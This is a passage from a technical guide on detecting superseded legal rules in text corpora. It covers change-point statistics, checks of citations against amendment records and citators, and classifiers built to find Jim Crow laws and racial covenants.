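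Trimming leaves five candidate dates in the invented corpus, from 1938 to 1958, and the value of 82 is far above either threshold. The thresholds assume a continuous range of dates, so they are stricter than five dates require. Real results are seldom this clear. Hansen's lecture notes test a forecasting model of US GDP with seven coefficients and quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest statistic was 27, just over the 1% threshold of 26.72. Hansen then simulated data with no break, keeping the real inputs, to see how often a value that large arose by chance. The p-value rose from 0.008 to 0.106, which is not significant. About 200 observations were too few for the large-sample threshold to be reliable, and a yearly series of legal text will usually have fewer.

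Trimming is a particular problem for superseded law because recent changes are the ones a model is most likely to get wrong. If a corpus runs from 1927 to 2026, leaving out the last 15% removes every possible break date from 2012 onwards. Hansen's notes describe a separate test for breaks near the end of a sample, which checks whether the last few observations fit the earlier pattern unusually badly.

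The estimated date also needs a range around it. Hansen dates a change in the volatility of US GDP to the third quarter of 1983. One method gives a 90% range of three quarters for that date, and another gives 13 years. Hansen isn't sure whether the wider ranges are too wide, so someone matching a break to a legal event should look at rulings and statutes from several years on either side.

### Several breaks

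A rule can change more than once, as California's fair housing law did in the 1960s. Trying every combination of three break dates would take on the order of *n*³ regressions. In *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, Bai and Perron (2003) reduced this to about *n*² operations for any number of breaks by fitting each stretch of the series once and then combining the stretches.

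Adding breaks always improves the fit, so a method that chooses their number has to charge for each one. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, minimise

Σ C(segment) + β*m*

where C measures how badly a single set of parameters fits a segment, *m* is the number of breaks and β is the penalty for each. C is often −2 times the log-likelihood. A common penalty is β = *p* ln *n*, where *p* is the number of parameters that each break adds.

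The search builds on a simple recursion. Let F(*s*) be the lowest cost for the data up to time *s*. If the last break before *s* came at time *t*, then everything up to *t* must already be split in the best way, so

F(*s*) = min over *t* < *s* of [F(*t*) + C(*t*+1, …, *s*) + β].

PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), the algorithm of Killick and colleagues, speeds this up by permanently discarding any *t* that can no longer be the last break. With ordinary likelihood costs, it can discard *t* as soon as F(*t*) + C(*t*+1, …, *s*) is at least F(*s*). The result is still exact, and when breaks keep appearing as the series grows, computing time rises roughly in proportion to the length of the series. Binary segmentation, an older method, finds the single best break, splits the data there and repeats the search on each part. Killick and colleagues found it faster than PELT in practice but substantially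 less accurate.

Each break in the invented corpus adds two parameters, a new share and a new date, so *p* = 2. With 800 documents, the penalty per break is 2 × ln 800, or about 13.4. A break at 1948 lowers the cost function by 82, far more than the penalty. The best second break, at 1963, would lower it by only another 0.5, so the method keeps only the 1948 break.

Speed hardly matters for a single legal series, since two centuries of monthly counts are only 2,400 observations, but it matters more for a developer who tests thousands of rules. The choice of penalty matters in both cases. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes an extension of PELT that finds the change points for a range of penalties. A break that appears only under a narrow range of penalties deserves little confidence.

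### Text that keeps arriving

A developer who adds new documents every month needs a method that updates as they come in. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, do this by tracking the *run length* *r*ₜ, which is the time since the last change. At each step, the run either grows by one or drops to zero. The probabilities update as follows:

P(*r*ₜ, *x*₁:ₜ) = Σ P(*r*ₜ | *r*ₜ₋₁) · P(*x*ₜ | *r*ₜ₋₁, data in the run) · P(*r*ₜ₋₁, *x*₁:ₜ₋₁)

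The sum runs over all earlier run lengths. The first factor is the prior probability of a change, the second is how well the current run predicted the new observation, and the third is the result of the previous step.

In the invented corpus, the count for 1948–1952 is 8 out of 100, after four periods at about 30. Suppose that before seeing any data, every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the run that began in 1928 continues, the probability of a count of 8 is about 4 in 10 million. If a new run starts, the probability is 1 in 101, because every count from 0 to 100 is then equally likely. If one period in ten begins a new run, and one compares only these two possibilities, the odds of a change are about 2,700 to 1. A single period is enough here because the fall is so large. A drop from 30 to 25 would take much longer to confirm.

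Adams and MacKay tested the method on three datasets, including a list of British coal mining explosions that killed ten or more men between 1851 and 1962. Their plot of the run-length probabilities marks the Coal Mines Regulations Act of 1887, but they did not test whether the act affected the accident rate. The data also record accidents, not text, so the example only shows how one might compare the date of a detected change with that of a statute.

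### Breaks in embeddings

An embedding can have hundreds of dimensions, and estimating a separate probability distribution for each segment is then hard. Kernel methods avoid this by measuring only how similar documents are to each other. A common measure is the Gaussian kernel

*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2*h*²)

which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The width *h* sets how quickly it falls. With this kernel, the cost of a segment of *L* documents is

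C = *L* × (1 − average similarity of all pairs in the segment)

where the pairs include each document with itself. A segment of similar documents has a low cost, and one that mixes two kinds of writing has a higher cost. The same penalised search can then find the breaks. It will respond to any change in the writing, including changes of subject, style or scanning quality.

For an experiment in *Distribution-free inference on the number of changepoints*, Hore and Ramdas (2026) arranged 1,500 reviews in a sequence and changed the proportion of positive ones after every 300, making four changes. DistilBERT, a small language model already trained to judge sentiment, turned each review into two numbers. The researchers ran kernel detection on every second review to get a provisional set of breaks, then used the remaining reviews to work out how many changes they could be confident of.

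Their method tests possible numbers of changes in increasing order. For each number, it tries every allowed placement of the breaks and shuffles the documents within each segment. If a placement includes all the real breaks, the order of documents within a segment carries no information, so the original order should look like any of the shuffled ones. If the original order stands out under every placement, the method rejects that number and tries the next. The first number it can't reject is a lower bound on the true number of changes. In the sentiment experiment, the bound was often 3 or 4. The task was easier than searching a real corpus because the researchers allowed breaks only at every fiftieth position and had created the changes themselves.

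Hore and Ramdas also proved that no useful upper bound on the number of changes exists without further assumptions. However alike two neighbouring documents look, they may have come from slightly different distributions. Any upper bound valid at 90% confidence must therefore equal the largest possible number of changes, which is 799 for 800 documents, at least 90% of the time. An analyst can use a corpus to show that writing about covenants changed at least once, but can't show that it changed exactly once without assuming something about how change happens. The lower bound itself assumes that documents in different segments are independent. Legal documents often aren't, because lawyers copy clauses from older deeds.

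### Tests on real collections

Bose and Mukherjee (2021), in *Changepoint Analysis of Topic Proportions in Temporal Text Data*, looked for breaks in English fiction from 1800 to 1922. They used 17,645 works, at most 150 from any year, so that the later decades would not dominate. They learned the topics from two thirds of the works. With the remaining third, they drew many random time intervals and tested whether the topic mix differed between the first and second half of each. To set the threshold, they rearranged the works so that both halves had the same mix and recorded how large the test statistic still became.

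The method found breaks in 1831, 1862 and 1908. Bose and Mukherjee count these as agreeing with the dates literary scholars usually give for the end of Romanticism (around 1830), the start of the late Victorian period (the late 1860s) and the start of the Modern era (the early 1910s), although the last two estimates are several years early. An error of that size is acceptable for literary eras, whose boundaries are conventions, but in dating a court ruling it would put several years of documents under the wrong law.

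PELT found only one break, in 1830, in a simpler series that measures the similarity of the most common words from one year to the next. A Bayesian method found breaks in the same series in 1817, 1820, 1830 and 1892. All three approaches detected the change around 1830 but disagreed about the other breaks.

The disagreement was greater for 281,891 abstracts of physics papers from 1995 to 2020. The topic method put breaks in August 1998, May 2008 and August 2011. PELT, again applied to word similarity, put them in May 1999, July 2004 and November 2008. The researchers attribute the 2011 break to the search for the Higgs boson, but they had no established list of turning points in physics to check the dates against. The choice of series can evidently matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

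Milošević and Perovic developed a method for a problem common in text collections, which is that the number of documents grows over time. Milošević and Perovic (2026), in *Change-Point Analysis of Textual Data*, compare how often a word has appeared by month *k* with how often it should have appeared if its frequency never changed. For one word, the difference is

*d*ₖ = *C*ₖ − (*M*ₖ/*M*) · *C*

where *C*ₖ counts the uses of the word up to month *k*, *M*ₖ counts all words up to then, and *C* and *M* are the totals for the whole period. The test statistic is

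*B* = max over *k* of *d*ₖ² / [π(1 − π) · *M*ₖ(*M* − *M*ₖ)/*M*]

with π = *C*/*M*. The full method follows several words at once. Using documents in place of words, the formula gives 76 for 1948 in the invented corpus, close to the 82 from the likelihood ratio.

The formula uses the amount of text as well as the number of months, so it works better when a collection is growing. In simulations where the number of documents doubled about every two years and nothing else changed, it gave false alarms in about 5% of runs, as intended, when its threshold was set by simulation. A competing method that used monthly proportions gave them in 13.5%. Historical collections often grow like this, so a developer who runs a standard test on yearly percentages can expect it to report too many breaks.

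Milošević and Perovic then applied the method to 68,542 abstracts of machine learning papers from 2007 to 2025, tracking the words "topic", "cluster" and "learn". They found breaks in October 2016, February 2018, November 2020 and December 2022. The last came just after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They suggest explanations for the others, such as the expansion of deep learning, but warn that a match in time is not evidence of a cause. So much happened in machine learning in those years that almost any month could be matched to some event.

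The number of breaks found depended heavily on the threshold. Words within a document are not independent, since a paper about clustering uses "cluster" many times, so a test that treats each word as separate evidence overstates the significance of breaks. The researchers therefore resampled whole documents to set the threshold. Four of the nine candidate breaks passed at the 5% level, but all nine would have passed with the simpler thresholds. Legal text probably has this problem more severely, because one long treatise can repeat a rule dozens of times and many websites may copy it.

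### What else can look like a change of regime

These tests can report a convincing break even when the decline is steady. Suppose the counts in the invented corpus had been 32, 29, 25, 21, 16, 12, 8 and 5. The total is still 148, but the share now falls gradually. The largest statistic is 37, again for 1948, and far above the threshold of 8.68. A second break would lower the cost by only about 6, less than the penalty of 13.4, so the penalised method also reports a single break. The difference shows in the neighbouring values, where the statistic drops only from 37 for 1948 to 36 for 1953, compared with a drop from 82 to 57 when the fall was abrupt. Anyone using these tests should therefore look at the whole set of values and compare the break with a model in which the share changes smoothly.

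Errors in dating documents have a similar effect. If a fifth of the documents from each period are dated one period too early and another fifth one period too late, the counts on either side of 1948 change from 31 and 8 to about 26 and 12, and the sharp fall looks more gradual. Even with perfect dates, five-year periods can place a change only at a boundary between periods. The invented corpus has a boundary in the right year because its periods were chosen to put one there.

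Writing can also lag behind the law, as racial covenants did after *Shelley*. If most writers had taken five years to change their habits, the statistic would have peaked at 1953, and a developer who took that as the end of the rule would have treated documents that asserted the rule during those five years as correct when written. Writing can change before the law too, if people expect a ruling or already find a rule distasteful. The tests estimate when people began to write differently, which may not be when the rule lost its force.

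For a norm with no official end, the change in writing is closer to the change one wants to date, but published text mostly records the views of people who publish. A norm may have faded among tenants long before it faded from property manuals.

Sparse early data makes real changes easy to miss. If only 20 documents had survived from before 1948, with 6 of them asserting the rule, the statistic for that year would fall from 82 to about 9. A test that left out the first 15% of the documents would exclude 1948 altogether. In Milošević and Perovic's simulations with growing collections, their test was best at detecting changes about 80% of the way through the period, when roughly half of the documents had appeared. Finding no break in a thin early record is therefore weak evidence that a norm was stable.

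A developer who tests the series for 1,000 rules at the 5% level should expect to find about 50 breaks even if no rule changed. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests guards against this, but Andrews's published thresholds stop at 1%, so the developer would have to simulate the much stricter thresholds needed. A joint test of all the series, which Hansen recommends as the more reliable guide when there are many coefficients, shows that some rule changed but not which one.

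The hardest errors to detect come from changes in which documents people collected. Suppose that 40% of deeds and 4% of newspaper articles assert the covenant rule, and that neither figure ever changes. If deeds make up 72% of the corpus before 1948 and 7% afterwards, the overall share of documents that assert the rule falls from 30% to 6.5%. That is almost exactly the fall in the invented corpus, even though deeds and articles each assert the rule as often as before. The test statistic would be just as large, and more documents would make it larger. The expansion of Common Crawl in 2017 can look like a break for the same reason.

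Hansen describes the same problem in regressions, where a shift in the inputs can make a stable relationship look broken. The simulation in the GDP example guards against this by keeping the real inputs. A developer could run a similar check on text, though this is only a suggestion so far. The developer would keep the actual number of deeds and articles in each period, simulate each type with one constant rate of assertion, and count how often a break as large as the observed one still appears. In the example of deeds and articles, such a break would appear in about half of the simulations, so the developer would discard the observed one.

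A simpler check is to run the test separately on each type of source. If deeds, newspapers and legal manuals all show a fall at about the same time, a change in how documents were collected is a much less likely explanation. Even then, the break describes the series as a whole, so a document's date alone isn't enough to determine its label.

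## Checking documents against the record of repeals, amendments and overruled cases

Legislatures and courts publish most changes in law with dates, so developers don't need statistical methods to detect them. A developer who knows roughly when a document was written can find the version of the cited law in force at that time and compare it with today's. Unlike a change-point test, this comparison gives a separate result for each document.

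The French and Bangladeshi projects described earlier removed repealed provisions from collections of statutes, which takes little more than a status field. Leaflets, textbooks and blog posts have no such field. Separate published systems carry out the steps needed to check these documents, but combining those steps to label a training corpus is only a proposal so far.

### From a citation to a label

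Consider an invented leaflet from 2019 which tells German tenants that, under section 574b of the Civil Code, they must object to a notice of termination in writing. A program could check it in five steps:

1. Extract the citation, "section 574b of the Civil Code".
2. Resolve it to one provision of one country's law, here § 574b(1) of the German Civil Code.
3. Look up the version in force on the document's date. In 2019 the provision required written form, which means a handwritten signature.
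4. Compare that version with the current text. Since 1 January 2025 the provision has required only "text form", so an email is enough.
5. Label the citation "changed in substance".

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), a benchmark of questions about German statutes, uses this real change as an example. The label would be "current" if the text had stayed the same, "reworded" if only the phrasing had changed, and "repealed" if the legislature had removed the provision.

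The program assigns these labels by comparing two versions of the law, without checking what the leaflet claims. If someone had written the same leaflet in 2026, the law on that date would match today's, so the program would label the citation "current" even though the leaflet states the old rule. The program therefore also has to check whether the passage agrees with the law in force when the leaflet was written.

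A document's date often doesn't need to be exact. If a leaflet could come from any year between 2015 and 2022, and no amendment took effect in those years, every possible date leads to the same version of the law.

Resolving a citation is harder when a legislature reorganises its statutes. China's Civil Code replaced several earlier laws, including the Contract Law. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) uses a published comparison volume to link the Code's 1,260 articles to earlier provisions where the volume identifies any. Without such links, a program would mark every citation of the Contract Law as repealed, even when the rule survives under a new article number.

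The comparison in step 4 can't rely on the number of changed words. To measure how much parliaments altered bills, *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts* (2016) counted an article as amended only if it had more than 25 edits. This threshold filters out small wording changes, but it would also filter out a change from "may" to "must". Prior, Schultz and Grabmair instead call a change substantive if it affects rights, obligations, requirements, deadlines, thresholds, percentages, amounts or jurisdiction. They had a language model apply this test while generating questions, and legal reviewers then accepted only 312 of the 697 results. One of the main reasons for rejection was that the change was only editorial.

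Some amendments change a legal rule and others change only its wording, and both kinds are common. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that, in 759 benchmark items on amended Thai law, the amendment changed the relevant rule in 428 and only the wording in the other 331.

It is safer to find the differences with an ordinary text-comparison program and ask a model only whether they matter. When *BLT* (2023) gave models a slightly altered provision of the U.S. Code and asked for its text, some returned the original wording, presumably from memory. Claude 2.1 did so in 17 of 1,000 attempts.

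### Databases that keep every version

Step 3 requires a database that keeps old versions of laws. *An Ontology-Driven Graph RAG for Legal Norms* (2025) describes one for Brazilian law. Each article is a permanent object, and an amendment, repeal or renumbering adds a dated version without erasing the earlier ones. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) uses a similar database for three Chinese codes, which covers 13 amended versions between 2000 and 2025 and gives each provision a start and end date. The lookup then only has to find the version in force on the document's date.

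An amending act can take effect in stages, so its date alone isn't enough to show when each change took effect. *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (2023) gives the example of a 2022 law that produced two successive versions of the same article of the Commercial Code, one effective from 26 October 2022 and the other from 1 January 2023.

Even a single version can need several dates. LegalRuleML, a machine-readable format for legal rules, distinguishes three, as Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, note:

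- *in-force time*, when the rule is part of the legal system
- *efficacy time*, when it can produce legal effects
- *application time*, the period to which those effects apply

A tax act might enter into force in March, become effective in July and apply to income earned since January. A database with only one of these dates would mislabel some of the tax advice from that year.

There is good evidence that looking up the right version of a law helps a model answer questions. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair extracted the date from each question and showed the model only provisions valid on that date. On questions about amendments made after its knowledge cutoff, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached a fully correct outcome 24% of the time unaided and 87% with this system. Much of that gain came from showing the model the statute at all, but accuracy also fell substantially when the researchers removed the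 date filter. They did not use the lookup to label training data.

### Rebuilding old versions from amendments

Some countries, such as Germany, have no official archive of past consolidated statutes (statutes with all amendments worked into the text). *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025) reports that a private website partly fills this gap from 2006 onwards. Even the official current texts can be out of date. On 30 July 2025, one consolidated text still didn't include an act that had taken effect on 14 May 2024.

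Courts sometimes apply superseded rules too. In October 2019 a German administrative court barred evening matches at SC Freiburg's new football stadium, relying on noise limits that a revised regulation had replaced two years earlier.

One can try to reconstruct missing old versions of a law from the official gazette. Amendments are usually written as instructions, such as "replace 3,000 with 5,000". Prior, Hof and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, apply such instructions to 908 paragraphs from four German codes and compared the results with the actual amended text.

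| Code | Exact match after one amendment | Exact match after a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal Code | 76% | 29% |
| Civil Code | 59% | 56% |
| Commercial Code | 53% | 27% |
| Income Tax Act | 30% | 2% |
| All four | 50% | 21% |

The 117 chains contained an average of 2.8 amendments. An error early in a chain can spread, because a later instruction may refer to words that an earlier one should have inserted.

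Automatic similarity scores of 93–99% made the results look much better, because swapping "and" for "or" barely affects the scores. But not every inexact match is a legal error. A legal expert read 100 of the inexact results and found that 48 changed the law materially, while 27 differed only cosmetically or left the meaning effectively unchanged. If that sample is typical, about 24% of all the single-amendment results changed the law materially.

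Part of the problem was that the researchers had to extract the amendments from multi-column PDF files, which introduced errors, especially for the Income Tax Act. They describe an older Japanese system that reached 99.5% accuracy with sixteen text patterns because it worked from structured files, and a Greek one that reached only 37% from inconsistent PDFs. *Algorithm for Automatic Legislative Text Consolidation* (Etcheverry, 2025) reports a success rate above 63% on a difficult French bill. A stronger model would probably improve on these figures, but a developer still needs to check reconstructed versions before using them to label other text.

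The German study also left out five gazettes with retroactive amendments, because its daily snapshots of the law did not show backdated changes. Retroactive law also complicates labelling, because an amendment passed a year after a leaflet was written can change what the law was on the day of writing, making a leaflet that was correct then wrong about that day.

### Citators

When a statute is amended, its text changes, but an overruled opinion keeps its original wording. Lawyers therefore use a *citator*, a service that lists the later cases citing an opinion and records how they treated it. Ogden's *Mastering the Lawless Science of Our Law* traces these indexes from early nineteenth-century attempts to the modern systems that Frank Shepard and others developed.

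The main American services are Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. Vanderbilt University Library explains that a red stop sign in Shepard's means a later court may have overruled or reversed the case. An orange Q means that the case's validity is in question, and a yellow triangle marks other negative treatment, including *distinguishing* the case, which means finding that its rule doesn't fit the new facts.

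Commercial citators employ legal editors but still often disagree. Paul Hellyer compared Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite on 357 citing relationships that at least one of them had marked as negative. All three had marked only 53 as negative, according to Niedringhaus (2019), in *Is it a “Good” Case?*. Shepard's and KeyCite missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative relationships, and BCite over two thirds.

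Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, used Hellyer's corrected labels to test whether language models could do a citator's work. The models sorted 239 citations into five categories, from neutral to invalidated. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 79% correct, but always answering "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65%. The best score on sixteen finer labels was 68%.

The most relevant category for finding superseded law is "invalidated", which covers overruled and reversed cases. Gemini found 21 of the 30 and wrongly flagged four others. Demir and Canbaz also scored the size of each mistake on a five-point scale, because confusing "invalidated" with "neutral" is much worse than confusing "criticised" with "questioned".

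The model made some errors because it misread what a judge was correcting. In one opinion, the court rejected a claimant's overly broad reading of an earlier case, *Kail v. Heckler*, and the model mistook this for the court limiting *Kail* itself. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports a similar confusion in small tests, where several models rejected valid citations because the surrounding passage distinguished or criticised a different case.

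### Recognising an overruled precedent

A developer without a citator could have a model read the later opinions. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* tested this in October 2025 with its 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases. The researchers gave five models the full text of each overruling opinion (median length about 17,600 words). The three tasks were to name every case the opinion overruled, to confirm that it overruled a given case, and to say whether the older case had overruled the newer one.

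| Model | Named the overruled cases | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3 | 2% | 1% | 97% |

A model can answer the reversed question from the dates alone, so the high scores there don't show that it understood the opinion. In the confirmation task the right answer was always yes, so the task could not measure how often models would declare a valid precedent overruled. GPT-5 wrongly said no 55 times, while Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly lost points by answering "unknown", which it did 131 times.

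When naming overruled cases, models often gave only one when there were several. For example, *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled two precedents, and an answer that named only one of them counted as wrong. Some answers were impossible, such as the claim that a 1925 case was overruled in 1914.

Accuracy fell on older opinions. GPT-5 named the right cases in 82% of pairs when the overruling decision dated from 1954 or later, 54% for 1882–1953 and 35% for 1810–1881. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell less, from 75% to 72% and then 65%. The earliest group has only 17 pairs, so the models' scores there reflect just 6 and 11 correct answers, but GPT-5's decline is also large in the middle group, which has 65 pairs. This is a problem for dating superseded law, since old opinions overruled much of it.

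All five models are from mid-2025, so current ones may well do better. Long opinions also seem to be the main difficulty. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025) describes a dataset of single sentences that either overrule earlier law or don't, and models trained on 2,000 of them could tell the difference very well. A pipeline could first find likely sentences and then have a stronger model work out which case each one overrules. The sentence test was fairly easy, though, because its negative examples were random sentences rather than ones that closely resembled overrulings.

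### When the record has gaps

In November 2026, Shah and colleagues found that giving a model a partial record of changes along with the documents can make the model worse at spotting replaced documents. They used internet technical standards in place of laws because the publisher of those standards records exactly which one replaced which.

Four models checked 48 answers, each written to wrongly cite a replaced standard as current. The models saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old standard and its replacement. When they were also given a correct record of the replacement, they caught 47 or 48 of the errors, but a simple lookup would have caught all of them.

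The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 of the old standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each model caught.

| Model | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

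When given only the texts, the models usually detected the replacement. When also given the record, they usually did not flag the error. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, helped little. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost detections for three models, but also brought back false alarms. For instance, GPT-5.5 again flagged 8 of 48 standards that a newer standard had only updated.

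A second random deletion produced the same drop. But the test was small, and the replacement documents often repeat the old title and abstract, which makes them easier to spot than many legal amendments. A cautious design, which Shah and colleagues did not test, would run the lookup and the model separately, without showing the model the record, and have a person review any disagreements.

In an earlier pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 wrong citations, but it also flagged as wrong 43 of 48 answers that cited an old standard for a date when it was still current. A model like that would treat nearly every old document as wrong when it was written.

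### What a lookup misses

A case can lose its authority on one point and keep it on others. NJLLA's *Three citators*, a small test by New Jersey law librarians, examined 30 cases that later courts had at least partly disapproved. Shepard's marked 27 of them "overruled". A developer can't determine from one signal for a whole case which of its points survived, so the label should apply to the proposition a document cites the case for.

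An overruling is not always final. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains that a later court may already have overruled the overruling case, so a program has to check that case's status too. The program also has to check that the later court had the power to overrule the earlier one.

A legal rule can end without any court overruling the case cited for it. A property manual from 1930 might cite *Corrigan v. Buckley* for the claim that courts will enforce racial covenants. *Shelley v. Kraemer* ended that practice without overruling *Corrigan*, which had left the question open, so a program that checks only for overruled cases would not flag the manual.

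Implied repeal causes the same problem for statutes. The later act doesn't mention the old one, so the database continues to show the old text as current. Someone may notice only when a judge has to choose between the two acts. In the comparable situation for cases, citators use the label "overruling recognized by" when a court acknowledges that an earlier decision overruled the case.

A lookup also fails when a document cites no statute or case, as with the 1935 St. Louis deed and most leaflets and web pages that state a rule in plain words. Finding these documents requires a classifier that analyzes the text of the passage.

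Even when a document cites a case, the record needed to check it may not be freely available. Demir and Canbaz needed 329 later opinions but found the full text of only 239 in CourtListener, a free collection of American cases. The free citator LawCite lists later cases that refer to a decision, according to PacLII's *LawCite Case and Article Help* page, but the list is useful only if someone can read the opinions in those cases.

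Shah and colleagues found no consolidated record of changes to India's rooftop solar regulations, so they used an AI system to extract one from 111 regulatory documents. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 34 of the system's links between old and new clauses and found that 5 involved no change. Nobody measured how many real changes the system missed.

### Cases about enslaved people

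American courts still cite cases in which enslaved people were parties or the property in dispute. *Citing Slavery* (Simard) found modern judges relying on these cases for contracts, property, evidence, procedure and many other subjects, mostly without mentioning slavery. *Changing the persistent legacy of slavery in the law* (Ward, 2024) reports that Simard and his students have collected more than 12,000 such cases and more than 40,000 that cite them. *The Precedential Weight of Slavery* (Simard, 2023) estimates that 18% of all reported American cases are within two citations of a case involving enslaved people.

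The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865 but named no cases. According to *Citing Slavery*, neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis, the databases that host KeyCite and Shepard's, flags slavery cases as questionable precedent. A developer who relied on their signals could therefore apply the label "current law" to an opinion that treats people as property.

Lawyers disagree about how much authority cases involving slavery still have. A review on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, separates the relatively few cases that directly regulated slavery, which are no longer good law, from the large majority that involved it only indirectly. Simard regards all of them as questionable authority. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy objects to a citation rule, inspired by Simard's work, that requires authors to flag such cases. The post argues that many of them carry no less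 authority than other cases on the points lawyers cite them for, such as the priority of federal judgment liens in *Pulliam v. Osborne*.

A developer can label the text without settling that dispute, but must label each proposition separately. An opinion from 1850 may treat a person as inheritable property, which has not been the law since 1865, and also state a rule of evidence that courts still apply.

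## Finding passages that state an old rule as if it still held

A developer needs a classifier to find passages that cite no law, such as the 1935 St. Louis deed. This is a model that estimates the probability that a passage states a superseded rule as binding. No published classifier seems to do exactly this for training data. The closest ones detect segregation laws, racial covenants, offensive text or facts that can go out of date.

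Two measures describe how well a classifier works. *Precision* is the share of flagged passages that do state an old rule as if it still held. *Recall* is the share of all such passages that the classifier flagged.

### Samples and labels

A classifier learns from passages that people have already labelled, so the labellers need a written guide. It should tell them to record separately whether a passage presents a rule as in force and whether the author approves of it, because an author can oppose a rule that is still in force. Before May 1948, for example, an editorial could condemn racial covenants while correctly warning readers that courts would enforce them.

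| Passage | Treats the rule as binding? | Approves of it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 deed containing a racial covenant | Yes | Yes |
| 1946 editorial urging courts to stop enforcing covenants | Yes | No |
| *Shelley*, quoting a covenant that courts may not enforce | No | No |
| 1955 letter regretting that courts no longer enforce them | No | Yes |

Only the first question separates passages that assert the rule from passages that report it. Labellers need enough surrounding text to answer it, because a clause on its own looks the same in a deed and in a judgment. They also need an "unclear" label. They don't need to know when the rule ended, since that date comes from the legal record.

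Two people should label some of the same passages independently. The percentage on which they agree can mislead when asserting passages are rare. If each labeller flags 1% of passages at random, they will still agree on 98% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Both are 98% for the random labellers, so κ is 0.

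Rarity also makes it hard to collect enough of these passages by random sampling. If 1% of passages state a superseded rule as current, a random sample of 2,000 will include only about 20 of them. Developers can add examples from keyword searches or existing lists, but a classifier trained on those will mostly learn to find similar passages.

### Jim Crow laws in North Carolina

On the Books, a project at the University of North Carolina, searched the laws the state passed between 1866 and 1967 for Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation. It began when a high school teacher asked the university's librarians for a list and they found that none existed. The closest source was a 1951 book by the lawyer Pauli Murray.

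The team used optical character recognition (OCR) to convert scanned pages into text, then split the text into individual laws. The state passed over 297,000 pieces of legislation in this period, according to UNC Libraries' *The Laws in Context*. The historian William Sturkey and the postdoctoral fellow Kimber Thomas then sorted a large sample into "Jim Crow" and "not Jim Crow". Sturkey explains in UNC Libraries' *University Libraries project uses machine learning to identify racist language* that they looked for anything that required racial segregation or stratification.

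The team also added laws that Murray and the legal scholar Richard Paschal had already identified (UNC Libraries, *Project Overview*). Hugging Face's *On the Books Training Set* has 1,785 examples. Library Journal's *UNC Libraries Machine Learning Project Analyzes States Jim Crow Laws* reports that the team trained the model on the laws classified as explicit.

The first version of the project listed 905 Jim Crow laws, according to Blackmon and Collins's review of it, *On the Books* (2021). The total later reached 1,939. An attorney read every law the model flagged and rejected 19%, for a precision of 81%, UNC Libraries' *Project Outcomes* reports. The false positives often came from words such as "white", "colored" and "race" used in other senses.

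The project gives no figure for recall, and UNC Libraries thinks the list is probably incomplete, because the model could find only laws with explicit language and many voting laws discriminated without mentioning race. The cost of the search is also unclear. The Daily Tar Heel's *On the Books* (2022) reports a $400,000 grant, but the grant may also have paid for other work.

*On the Books* (Henley, Bruckner and colleagues, 2023) reports that teams in South Carolina and Virginia were adapting the method. Virginia's team worked with more than 730,000 single sentences and labelled 1,383 of them for training. Its guide included an "uncertain" label and a label for whether each discriminatory law was overt or covert. The University of Virginia's *From Books to Images to Laws to Sentences* reports that the best of five algorithms, XGBoost, was right 93% of the time. XGBoost combines many decision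 trees, and it did better than the small language model DistilBERT.

### Racial covenants in Santa Clara County

When California ordered counties to find and redact racial covenants, Santa Clara County had 84 million pages to search. In a manual trial, two employees read 89,000 pages and found about 400 covenants. Surani and colleagues then built a classifier to detect covenants in the county's 5.2 million pages from before 1980.

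The researchers started with 3,000 pages that contained words such as "Negro" or "Mongolian", and a data-labelling company helped them mark the covenants. After training a first model, they checked every page it flagged and a sample of the pages it didn't flag, then added the corrected labels to the training data for later models. The final set had 3,801 pages, including some from other states, and 79% of the pages contained a covenant.

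The researchers used about 80% of these pages to fine-tune Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They tested it and four simpler methods on the other 739 pages.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 91.3% | 97.1% |
| Keyword search allowing for misspellings | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples in the prompt | 99.3% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5, two examples in the prompt | 92.6% | 96.1% |
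| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 100% | 99.4% |

Running the fine-tuned model on all 5.2 million pages took six days and cost $258 in computing. Surani and colleagues estimate that using GPT-3.5 would have cost $13,634 and that paying an employee to read every page would have cost about $1.4 million. The $258 doesn't cover the labelling, the researchers' time or the county's legal review.

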